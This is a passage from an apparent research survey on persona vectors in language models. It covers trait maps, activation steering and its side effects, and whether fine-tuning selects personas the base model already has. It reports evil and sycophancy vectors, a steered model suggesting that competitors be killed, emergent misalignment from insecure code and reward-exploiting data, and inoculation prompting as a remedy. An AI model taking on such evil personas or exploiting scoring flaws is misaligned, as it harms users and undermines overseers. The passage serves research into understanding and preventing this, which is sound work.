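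The effect is visible in a version trained on 21 billion tokens. When the model continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors, it normally wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Adding a random vector of the same size, or one made from the same completions with shuffled labels, had almost no effect on the traits. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect, so disturbing the model's activations is not enough to explain the results.

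Vectors from the base model also steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and those from later in pre-training generally worked better. During post-training, SFT weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, and direct preference optimisation (which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers) then weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference.

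The main results also held in Apertus-8B, another open model, although its earliest available version was already 1.4% of the way through training. One important exception was that evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant. The evidence covers only four traits and two fairly small models, but it suggests that a map of base-model vectors can be relevant to an assistant. It does not establish whether fine-tuning uses these same directions.

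The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pre-training, yet both could steer the model towards those traits. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the one correct direction for a trait, and another direction that also works might have quite different cosines with the vectors for other traits on the map.

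### Different prompts bring out different kinds of evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared three ways of eliciting evil from the finished base model. The first is the description method above. In the dialogue method, the prompt shows Alex giving cruel advice in short conversations, such as suggesting that a friend frighten a colleague by using the colleague's secret, and stops just before Alex's next line. In the narration method, the prompt contains a few short stories about malicious people, and the model continues a new story from a neutral opening.

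Description was the most efficient method, with 72% of its pairs of completions passing the filter, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but steering with each one raised the judge's score for evil. The following table shows the increases in points, out of 100. Without steering, the average score was below 2.

| Source of vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
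|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

The test format mattered more than the source of the vector. All three vectors had their largest effect on dialogue, where the narration vector did better than the dialogue vector. The dialogue vector's effect on stories was too small to be statistically significant.

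The team then classified the evil completions by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm for a moral cause, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. The description vector produced more harm from wounded pride than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more harm for a moral cause and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector produced more sadism. The prompt format affects the kind of evil produced, but the effect differs between models.

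Motives also changed during pre-training. Sadism became more common in the evil completions of both models. In sycophantic completions, avoiding direct criticism became steadily less common in OLMo but not in Apertus.

This is a problem for a map with a single entry for evil, because a vector dominated by sadism would presumably be close to spite, while one dominated by moral crusading might be closer to punitiveness. The researcher could give each motive its own entry, or extract every trait in several formats and check which cosines stay the same. The choice of judge seems to matter much less. When the team replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model, the new vectors had cosines of about 0.93 or more with the originals.

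### From many vectors to a map

*The Assistant Axis* has the largest map of this kind for several models. It covers three assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its 240 trait vectors come from Chen's procedure and have 28,680 pairwise cosines. The paper summarises them with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first few directions account for most of the variation, a point's position along them describes it fairly well.

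Four components accounted for 70% of the variation among the trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The researchers named the first three by looking at which traits lay at each end:

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulated to reactive | Regulated to reactive | Agreeable to antagonistic |
| 2 | Understated to expansive | Analytical to intuitive | Analytical to intuitive |
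| 3 | Flexible to imposing | Accessible to erudite | Accessible to erudite |

In all three models, the first component separates traits that developers encourage in assistants, such as being calm and conscientious, from traits they discourage, such as being flippant or bitter.

The same paper made vectors for 275 roles, including consultant, bard and leviathan. A role has no natural opposite, so the paper averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average over all roles. It made separate vectors for answers that stayed fully in character and for answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Role vectors were more varied than trait vectors in two of the models. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

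The first role component measures closeness to the default assistant, with fantastical characters such as bards at the far end. When each component is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the assistant is extreme on the first, about 0.03 from the end opposite the bards, but fairly average on the other leading components, at least 0.27 from either end.

These role components summarise the characters well, but in ordinary conversations they accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the network's activations. The rest presumably reflects the text's topic and sentence structure.

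Like factors, principal components depend on which traits the researcher includes. Geng and colleagues used 385 scales from an online quiz about fictional characters and found that the first component ran roughly from ignorant to knowledgeable and the second from cold to warm. The two accounted for 59% of the variation. They resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 from people's judgements of personality, but they differ from the leading components in *The Assistant Axis*. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the list of traits and how much from the model.

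A component that accounts for much of the variation may not control behaviour either. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that the directions of greatest variation did not work for steering. But in *The Assistant Axis*, the first role component worked about as well as a vector made by subtracting the average role from the default assistant. Researchers therefore need to test each component before treating it as a cause of behaviour.

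### Does the base model have the same map?

The researchers tested whether the role components exist before post-training by giving the base version of Gemma the answers that the assistant version had written in each role. The first three components in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the assistant. Because both models processed exactly the same text, this suggests only that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads them. It might still write quite different characters of its own.

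Steering provides better evidence. The researchers extracted the vector that separates the assistant from other roles in post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, and added it to the base versions. The base models then continued phrases such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more narrators who were therapists or consultants and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind, more often. Gemma's narrators also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

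The direction evidently represented a type of helpful person before post-training, and probably became associated with being an AI later. But this concerns only one direction. The study did not extract the 240 traits from a base model's own writing, which would be the most direct way to map its personas as vectors.

### If persona space is curved

Cosine similarity compares two fixed directions, so it works well if a trait has the same direction everywhere in the space of personas. If that space is curved, the direction of "more cruel" may depend on whether one starts from a schoolteacher or a pirate, just as north in London and north in Sydney are different directions in three-dimensional space.

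*PersonaManifold* argues that the space of personas is curved. It used short descriptions and characters from literature to place about 2,000 personas in the activation space of each of three assistants, then measured the distance between personas in several ways. The simplest was a straight line. Another, the geodesic distance, follows the shortest route through neighbouring personas, as an aircraft follows the surface of the Earth instead of tunnelling through it. The paper's version of this distance also counts a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ.

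To compare these measures, they tested how often each one correctly picked which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time, cosine similarity 61.5% and geodesic distance 68.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Even 68.2% is rather low, because the researchers chose cases in which one candidate's behaviour differed from the third persona's at least three times as much as the other's did. Adjusting straight-line distance for how much personas vary in each direction raised its accuracy to 64.3%, so some of the improvement did not come from using curved routes.

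The geodesic route improved accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points for pairs of personas where it differed most from a straight line, and by 1 to 1.5 points where the two routes were nearly the same. Professionals such as teachers and doctors formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were more isolated.

The experiments measured distances between whole personas, not angles between traits, but they suggest that maps made from straight vectors could be inaccurate. For example, cruelty and dishonesty might have a cosine of 0.6 among ordinary narrators and −0.2 among soldiers in war stories. A single vector for each trait would blend the two groups, and the cosine between those vectors might be wrong for both. Curvature would therefore cause the most trouble for the fictional villains and other rare characters that matter most for safety.

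When Geng and colleagues extracted vectors for the same scale from different pairs of characters, the vectors had a median correlation of 0.60, compared with almost zero for vectors from different scales. Some of the variation must be noise, since each vector came from a small number of answers. A trait's direction thus seems to be similar but not identical across characters. To check whether this affects a map, a researcher can extract the vectors separately for narrators, fictional characters and AI systems, then compare the three tables of cosines.

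### What a cosine measures

Some cosines between trait vectors are surprisingly large. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately at right angles, but they found cosines of 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless. They suggest that the last comes from texts that describe anxious people as inattentive. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found an average cosine of only 0.08 to 0.09 between Big Five vectors in two models, although positive and negative values can cancel in an average. The pattern of cosines was similar in all four of its models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. Something the models share must produce this pattern, but it needn't be a tendency for the traits to occur together.

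Two traits may have similar vectors because their descriptions overlap. One of the prompts that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to generate evil stories defines evil partly as using deception. A vector from those stories would resemble a dishonesty vector even if the model did not otherwise associate evil with dishonesty. To prevent this, researchers can write descriptions that don't mention other traits on the map, and leave out near-synonyms such as cruel and unkind.

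Geng and colleagues tested how much near-synonyms matter. They used 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters, on scales such as cowardly to brave, to calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlated across 2,000 characters. The correlations agreed with the similarities between the model's vectors at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the team removed pairs that people treat as nearly the same trait. Shared vocabulary can't explain all of this, since the vectors also worked on text with almost no trait words. For 256 characters not used to make the vectors, the team compared the activations for their quoted dialogue with every vector. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings.

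The human table is also a trait map, made by scoring a population of characters. The result therefore suggests that vectors can recover much of the same information. But the ratings may reflect what the volunteers assumed about which traits go together. The team had also used the ratings to pick the characters named in its prompts. If the most cunning characters are also ruthless, naming them would bring that correlation from the human ratings into the vectors. On the 220 scales that allowed a comparison, including characters in the prompts raised agreement from 0.64 to 0.78, so most of the agreement did not depend on them.

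A shared style can raise the cosine between the vectors for two unrelated traits. Fictional villains, for example, tend to be theatrical as well as wicked. Suppose the vectors are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), with a cosine of 0. If both prompts also make the model more theatrical, and this adds 3 to the last number of each vector, the vectors become (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) and their cosine rises to 0.5.

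When Geng's team applied its persona vectors to Little John's blunt dialogue from the Robin Hood stories, he came out as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. The team also tested whether a single direction shared by all the vectors could explain its results. Subtracting the average vector made almost no difference. But the order of the two ends of each scale is arbitrary, so a style shared by all the unpleasant ends would mostly cancel out in the average, and subtracting the average would leave most of that style in place. A tougher test, removing the first principal component, lowered the agreement with human ratings from 0.76 to 0.61.

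A more general remedy is to compare traits only across formats, for example a cruelty vector from dialogue with a dishonesty vector from stories. A style that belongs to one format then can't raise the cosine. Changing the format also makes vectors for the *same* trait less similar, as it did for evil, so the researcher should correct for this as one would for an unreliable questionnaire:

corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

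Here c is the cosine between vectors from different formats. If cruelty and dishonesty have a cosine of 0.3, and each trait's own vectors from different formats have a cosine of 0.45, the corrected value is 0.67. This procedure would not remove a style that villains have in every format. To remove that, the researcher could have another model rewrite all the answers in the same plain style and at the same length before recording the activations.

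**Traits that appear in the same answers.** A model asked to be cruel may also lie. Suppose that the first number in an activation depends only on cruelty and the second only on dishonesty, so the network represents them quite separately. Measure each trait in its own standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them across the answers. The cruelty vector then points along (1, r) and the dishonesty vector along (r, 1), so their cosine is

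2r / (1 + r²)

When r is 0.5, the cosine is 0.8, as in the earlier example. When r is 0.2, the cosine is 0.38, nearly twice r. Under these assumptions, a table of cosines would rank pairs of traits correctly but make weak correlations look much stronger than they are. The cosines would still help a researcher who wants to know which traits occur together, but the correlation between traits would distort a test of whether the network handles both in the same way. If the judge scores every answer for both traits, the researcher can remove much of this distortion by choosing cruel and kind answers that are equally honest.

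The cosine between two vectors matters most for prediction if the same activity in the network produces both behaviours. Only an intervention can establish this, such as removing what the vectors have in common and checking whether both become less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did something similar by forcing all its Big Five vectors to be at right angles. Steering became much weaker, so the researchers separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They conclude that the traits rely on shared structure that the model needs in order to respond sensibly. The weaker steering shows that the overlap has a function, but that function could be producing fluent text in a certain style.

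A more direct test is to add the cruelty vector and measure dishonesty, then do the reverse. If the traits share a cause, each vector should affect the other trait on questions that differ in topic and format from those used to make the vectors. In the steering experiments by Ong and colleagues, cosines between vectors predicted such side effects poorly, so the effects must depend mostly on other factors.

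## Steering one trait and measuring the others

The cosine between two persona vectors shows how similarly a model represents two traits, but not whether changing one changes the other. To test this, a researcher can add one trait's vector to the model's activations while it writes answers, then score those answers for every trait on the map. Some papers on steering personality describe traits as nearly independent, and others describe them as entangled. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the traits and models used, the steering strength, and how the results were summarised.

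### How the test works

Feng and colleagues steer by replacing the activation h at one layer with

h + αv

where v is the persona vector and α (alpha) is the strength, or dose. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait, and an α of 0 leaves it unchanged. The researcher raises α in steps and has the model answer the same questions at each step. If the vector works, the score for the target trait should rise steadily with the dose.

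To measure a side effect, one can calculate how much trait B changes for each point that trait A changes:

side effect of A on B = [B(+α) − B(−α)] / [A(+α) − A(−α)]

Here A(α) and B(α) are the average scores at steering strength α. Comparing +α with −α is safer than comparing +α with the baseline. If steering in either direction makes the text sloppier, and sloppy text scores higher on B, then B(+α) and B(−α) both rise, and the increase mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

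Steering keeps the questions the same and changes only the activations, so if carelessness rises with the strength of the added vector, the vector caused it. Sampling personas can't show this. Nervousness and carelessness might go together in a sample only because many of the nervous narrators are students rushing to finish an essay.

This still doesn't prove that nervousness causes carelessness, because a vector made from nervous answers that were also careless will raise both traits. A missing side effect is easier to interpret. If nervousness rises a lot and carelessness has room to rise but doesn't, the model can produce nervousness without carelessness. A random vector of the same length is a useful control because it shows how much any disturbance of that size changes each trait.

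The results also depend on the steering method and the layer. *The Steerable Self* compared several methods in small Llama models and found that adding a vector gave the most consistent results in both directions. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding the carelessness vector at layer 20 with an α of 1 raised the carelessness score from about 3 to 84 out of 100. The same α produced a score of only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25.

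### When the dose is too large

A large α pushes the activations outside the range that later layers normally process, and the text starts to break down. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) steered three assistants towards different kinds of empathetic reply. The models' perplexity on ordinary text rose modestly at an α of 1 or −1, and more at 2. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) found diminishing returns from strong steering for all Big Five traits.

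Broken text can distort a trait map because the judge still scores it. A confused, repetitive answer may seem careless, anxious and rude, which would make three unrelated traits look connected. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* gives an example from Llama-3-8B steered away from conscientiousness. The model's answer about how it would approach an essay begins with a plan to improvise, switches to playing video games instead, and ends with "I can't even think straight! My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!"

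The anxiety in this answer may be a real side effect, since the paper's vectors for conscientiousness and neuroticism have a cosine of −0.41. But the model may also have been close to breaking down. In the paper's questionnaire tests, steering it away from conscientiousness lowered its average fluency score from 4.7 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers scored only the trait they were steering, so they did not measure how much neuroticism changed.

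Their rule was to use the highest α that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above, although a few of the reported scores are slightly lower. A similar fluency limit would be sensible for a trait map. This paper's α values (4 to 12) aren't comparable with those of Feng's team (−1 to 2), because the two scaled their vectors differently. It makes more sense to compare side effects at α values that change the target trait by the same amount.

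### From nervous to careless

Feng and colleagues measured one side effect in detail by adding the nervousness vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scoring the model's answers for nervousness and carelessness. The vectors for these two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

| Strength of the nervousness vector (α) | Nervousness score | Carelessness score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
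| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest steering strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. At an α of 1, carelessness rose 24% as much as nervousness. The researchers conclude that steering remains highly targeted.

However, carelessness began near the bottom of the scale, and its score rose more than sixfold. On the log-odds scale that Hunter and colleagues use, which gives more weight to changes near the ends, the side effect is about 37% of the main effect at α = 2 and 76% at α = 1. These figures are rough because they come from average scores, not individual answers. The same four rows can therefore make the traits look fairly independent or closely linked, depending on the scale used.

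The cosine between the two vectors correctly predicted that steering with the nervousness vector would raise carelessness, but it gave a poor estimate of how much. The carelessness vector raised carelessness by 81 points at an α of 1. If the two vectors are about equally long, the nervousness vector's component along the carelessness vector is 60% of that vector's length, so a linear forecast would be a rise of about 49 points. The actual rise was 7.7 points. Carelessness may change very little until steering passes some threshold, or the two vectors may mostly share something other than carelessness.

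The team also tested how often the steered model complied with harmful requests. Without steering, it complied 25.3% of the time. The carelessness vector raised this to 29.1%, and the nervousness vector lowered it to 21.1%. The differences are small, but they illustrate why one can't chain entries in a trait map. The nervousness vector made the model more careless, so chaining would have wrongly predicted that it would raise compliance.

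To test more directly whether the traits are independent, the researchers held the outgoing vector at an α of 1 and varied the α of the compassion vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion moved only from 84.2 to 86.1. They take this as evidence that the two traits are causally independent.

Another of their results points the other way. The compassion vector at an α of −1 lowered the compassion score by 19 points (from 90.8 to 71.8) on its own, but by only 5.7 points when combined with the outgoing vector. The outgoing vector seems to have protected the model's compassion, an interaction that the extraversion scores alone would not show.

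### Removing the overlap between vectors

If side effects come from what two vectors share, removing the overlap should remove the side effects. Suppose u and v are vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c. Subtracting the part of u that lies along v gives

u′ = u − cv

which is at right angles to v. The order matters, because v stays intact while u loses everything the two had in common.

Subtracting the overlap from both vectors at once reverses the sign of their cosine instead of making it zero. If u and v are unit vectors with cosine c, the dot product of u − cv and v − cu is −c(1 − c²), and each has a squared length of 1 − c², so their cosine is −c. Ha and colleagues report this pattern in Llama-3.1. After they removed from each of three vectors whatever it shared with the other two, cosines of −0.29 and −0.45 became +0.29 and +0.45.

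As described earlier, forcing all the Big Five vectors to be at right angles weakened control in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. The paper's other measurements help explain why. Three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among its five trait vectors in each of four models. For five unrelated vectors of equal length, the figure would be only 60%, or 75% after subtracting their average. The trait vectors lay mostly in three dimensions, so putting all five at right angles meant moving them into directions that had less to do with personality.

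In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared unmodified Big Five vectors with partly and fully orthogonalised ones in two models. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits independent control of each trait.

Steering one trait can change another even when their vectors are nearly at right angles. Ha and colleagues scored replies to people seeking support on three qualities, each from 0 to 2: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the situation, and asking questions. In Llama-3.1, the vectors for acknowledging feelings and asking questions had a cosine of only 0.08. Steering towards questions raised the question score by 0.57 and lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.225, a change 39% as large. Steering towards acknowledgement hardly changed the question score (+0.01).

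The researchers suggest that questions replace words that would have acknowledged the person's feelings. If so, the side effect comes from the limited space in a reply, and making the vectors exactly perpendicular would not remove it. Side effects also varied between models. In Qwen2.5, the acknowledgement vector raised the question score by 0.115, about as much as it raised the acknowledgement score (0.100).

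*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead makes each new steering vector from activations that already include the effects of the earlier ones. Without this step, the method was significantly less successful at producing several traits together. A vector made from the unsteered model may therefore be wrong once another trait has changed.

### Pushing two traits at once

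*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) has the largest set of trait combinations. It audits 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers raised the steering strength α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. In Qwen, exaggeration rose the most, by an average of 42 points.

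Zeng's team then took 19 general traits in Qwen and steered towards all 171 possible pairs, with both vectors at an α of 2.5. They compared each trait's score with the score it had reached alone:

| Result | Pairs | Average cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits stayed strong | 64 | 0.13 |
| One trait stayed strong and the other fell | 67 | −0.02 |
| Both traits fell by more than 20 points | 40 | 0.24 |

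In all 40 pairs where both traits fell, both were steerable traits rather than natural ones. One of these pairs was anger and evil, which seem compatible. The pairs that failed also had the most similar vectors on average, so similar vectors did not guarantee that two traits would combine well.

Steering too strongly could explain much of this. Adding two equal-length vectors at right angles gives a vector 41% longer than either, equivalent to an α of about 3.5 for a single vector. With a cosine of 0.24, the equivalent is about 3.9. Both are well above the highest dose in the single-trait tests, and the combined dose is largest when the vectors point the same way. The audit includes no coherence scores or random-vector controls, so we can't tell how many pairs failed because the traits conflict and how many because the text broke down.

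The side effects of combined vectors can be much more predictable at lower steering strengths. When Feng and colleagues added vectors for nervousness and inventiveness together, each at an α of 1, the carelessness score was 11.2, which equals the baseline of 2.8 plus the vectors' separate side effects of 7.7 and 0.7.

Zeng and colleagues had more success using vector geometry to predict how strongly each trait would respond to its own vector. For traits left out of the calculation, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.6. These predictions may help a researcher choose which traits to steer. But the audit doesn't provide a table of side effects, because Zeng and colleagues scored only the traits they were steering towards.

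### Prompting and steering change different things

A prompt and a steering vector can both make a model more careless, but they produce different activations. *Persona Non Grata* compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations under three ways of inducing a trait: a prompt with a short description, a prompt with a description and five sample exchanges, and steering. In the later layers, activations under the two kinds of prompt had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other, but only 0.11 to 0.20 with activations under steering.

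The steering may have been too strong for a fair comparison. The paper used an α of 4 for some of these analyses, whereas an α of 1 came closest to matching the prompts in how strongly the model expressed the traits. Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far as the prompts did.

Differences in how far the two methods push the activations probably can't explain such low cosines on their own, though. If both methods pushed in the same direction, at right angles to the original activations, the cosine between the resulting activations couldn't fall below about 0.74, even if one push were five times as large as the other. Steering and prompting therefore seem to push in different directions, although steering too strongly may have added to the difference by disrupting later layers.

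Ha and colleagues found a related mismatch using prompts alone, so overly strong steering can't explain it. Telling a model what kind of person it was could change its empathy scores considerably, but the three empathy vectors accounted for only about 3% of the resulting change in activations, measured by squared length. Three random directions would account for less than 0.1%, so the vectors were relevant. Some of the rest of the change is probably unrelated to empathy, since a persona affects many other things. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that explicit descriptions of personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors.

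A trait map therefore depends on how the researcher elicited the traits. If carelessness accompanies nervousness under prompting but not under steering, both results may be correct, because the two methods changed different things. A table that combined them would be hard to interpret. The method also matters for traits that a model refuses to show. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, gpt-oss-20b wouldn't produce the evil answers that the standard method needs to make a vector. The team instead took an evil vector from a version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the evil score to as high as 62.

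### Independent dials or entangled traits?

The average cosine between traits can be low even when the traits are correlated, because negative cosines pull it down. In *Persona Non Grata*, the averages for Llama and Gemma were low partly because neuroticism had negative cosines with some of the other traits in both models. Claims that traits are nearly independent often rely on low averages like these.

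The table of cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* shows how much it can matter which end of a trait is measured. Its ten cosines range from −0.55 to 0.68 and average 0.01, which would suggest that the traits are independent. All four negative values involve neuroticism. Measuring emotional stability instead, in the same model, reverses that vector, which makes all ten cosines positive and raises their average to 0.39.

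The average cosine also differs between models, although the patterns of cosines are similar. In *Persona Non Grata*, the average was 0.15 in one Qwen3.5 model and 0.22 in another, about twice as high as in Llama and Gemma. Within Llama, the average fell by about 0.11 from the earliest layers measured to the latest, so two teams could get different averages just because they used different layers.

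The choice of traits also has a large effect on the results. Psychologists chose the Big Five partly because they are fairly distinct, whereas acknowledging someone's feelings and interpreting their situation are parts of the same skill. Steering strength can also distort the results. Weak steering may produce side effects too small to detect, and very strong steering may damage the text enough to change every score.

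These results suggest that traits are entangled, but loosely enough that a developer can often change one much more than another. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Someone designing a nervous character for a game might accept a carelessness score of 18, but a developer trying to prevent a rare and dangerous behaviour would be more concerned that the score had risen sixfold.

A model's initial scores can also hide side effects. Before any steering, Feng and colleagues' assistant scored 96 for calm, 94 for dependability and 91 for compassion, so a vector that would make most characters calmer could hardly raise its calm score. This is a good reason to repeat the tests on a base model, where researchers can start from characters who are anxious, unreliable or unkind.

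## Does fine-tuning select a persona the base model already has?

A trait map of a base model can predict the side effects of fine-tuning only if three things are true. The relevant personas must exist before fine-tuning. Their traits must still correlate in roughly the same way after post-training, because developers usually fine-tune an assistant rather than a base model. And fine-tuning must work mainly by changing the weights of existing personas rather than creating new ones.

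Researchers have gathered evidence on all three, though seldom with a trait map in mind. The dates of their experiments matter because a theory gains more support from results it predicted than from results it explained afterwards. Marks and colleagues set out *the persona selection model* in February 2026.

### Do the personas exist beforehand?

The most direct evidence comes from the network's activations. *The persona selection model* describes work by Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), who broke GPT-4o's activations into thousands of features, each active only on certain kinds of text. One feature controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other, and steering with it could increase or suppress the bad behaviour. The same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Fine-tuning on bad examples had apparently made the model use something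 it had already learned from those characters' speech.

Such findings may exaggerate how much a model reuses from pre-training. Marks and colleagues point out that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers would find more of the pre-training features.

Tice and colleagues (2026), whom the same essay cites, avoid this problem by changing the characters in the pre-training text. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved ones.

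If training on insecure code only eroded an assistant's safety training, it should have little effect on a base model, which never had any. Schreiber and Goldstein included base models in their comparison of insecure and secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base each became significantly more misaligned after insecure code, by 2.29 and 1.00 points on a ten-point scale, but only in one of two training runs. This is weak evidence that the hostile characters were there before post-training. They also found that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment (a correlation of −0.60), which fits the erosion account better, but they add that those models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

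Developers can also add personas after pre-training. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A map of the model's personas made before it trained on such documents would not include Pangolin.

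### What post-training does to persona effects

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared base models with their trained versions in seven pairs, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They described a person in the prompt, asked for a choice between answers A and B, and then changed one of 57 attributes, such as the person's tolerance for risk. The effect of an attribute is the resulting change in

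z = log p(A) − log p(B)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. If x is the effect in the base model, the simplest forecast for the trained model is gx, with the same multiplier g for every attribute.

Effects generally kept their direction after training, but their average size ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base level, depending on the model. The simple forecast scored between 0.62 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming attributes have no effect. A base model is therefore useful for predicting its assistant's behavior, but much of the pattern changes.

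Some of that change is systematic. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. Zhou's team gave each combination its own multiplier, fitted on 181 questions. On 45 new questions, this improved the score by 0.031 in OLMo-3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5. The gains in the other five models were not statistically significant.

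A trait map can change a great deal if post-training multiplies the effects of some attributes more than others. In an invented example, two traits depend on how religious and how wealthy a persona is, and these attributes are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. A one-unit increase in religiousness raises both traits by 1, while a one-unit increase in wealth raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. These effects cancel, so the traits' correlation is zero. If post-training doubles the effects of religiousness and halves those of wealth, the covariance becomes 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75 and each trait's variance becomes 4.25. The correlation rises to 0.88, although every effect keeps its direction.

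Most of the uneven change seems to happen early in post-training. Zhou's team followed three models through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation. A single multiplier removed only 3% to 37% of the error from assuming no change during supervised fine-tuning, but 69% to 78% during direct preference optimisation. A map made after supervised fine-tuning might therefore be a better guide to the finished assistant than a map of the base model.

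A developer can't work out the multipliers on one model and apply them to another. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, adjusting only the overall strength, in 40 of 42 cases the forecast was worse than one that used a single multiplier for everything. These experiments measured responses to descriptions in a prompt, so they don't show directly whether traits that occur together in sampled personas still do after post-training.

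Post-training also affects text outside the assistant's replies. In one test in *the persona selection model*, a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The text stops just before the result, and the model continues the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes equal probability. One possible explanation is that the other characters have taken on the assistant's preferences. In that case, post-training has changed the personas themselves as well as how likely each one is.

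### Results explained afterwards

Emergent misalignment and the basic idea that a model simulates characters had both been known for at least a year when Marks and colleagues published their account. But nobody seems to have used that idea to predict that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would make it hostile.

They also explained afterwards why a model that learned archaic bird names then wrote as if it were living in the 19th century. Betley and colleagues named effects like this *weird generalisation* in December 2025. The case is valuable because the erosion of safety training can't explain it. No safety training concerns how many states the United States has. The bird names are connected to the number of states because an author who uses the old names probably lived when there were 38.

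Inoculation prompting is also earlier work. In a simple first experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both on unrelated questions. Next, they repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the instruction for the test. The model now answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish but not the capitals.

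The method also works on emergent misalignment. The team tested it on three sets of training data that each made the model broadly misaligned: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in a scoring system, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

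Tan and colleagues explain this by arguing that when an instruction makes the answers more predictable, there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on this knowledge worked only after the model had learned it.

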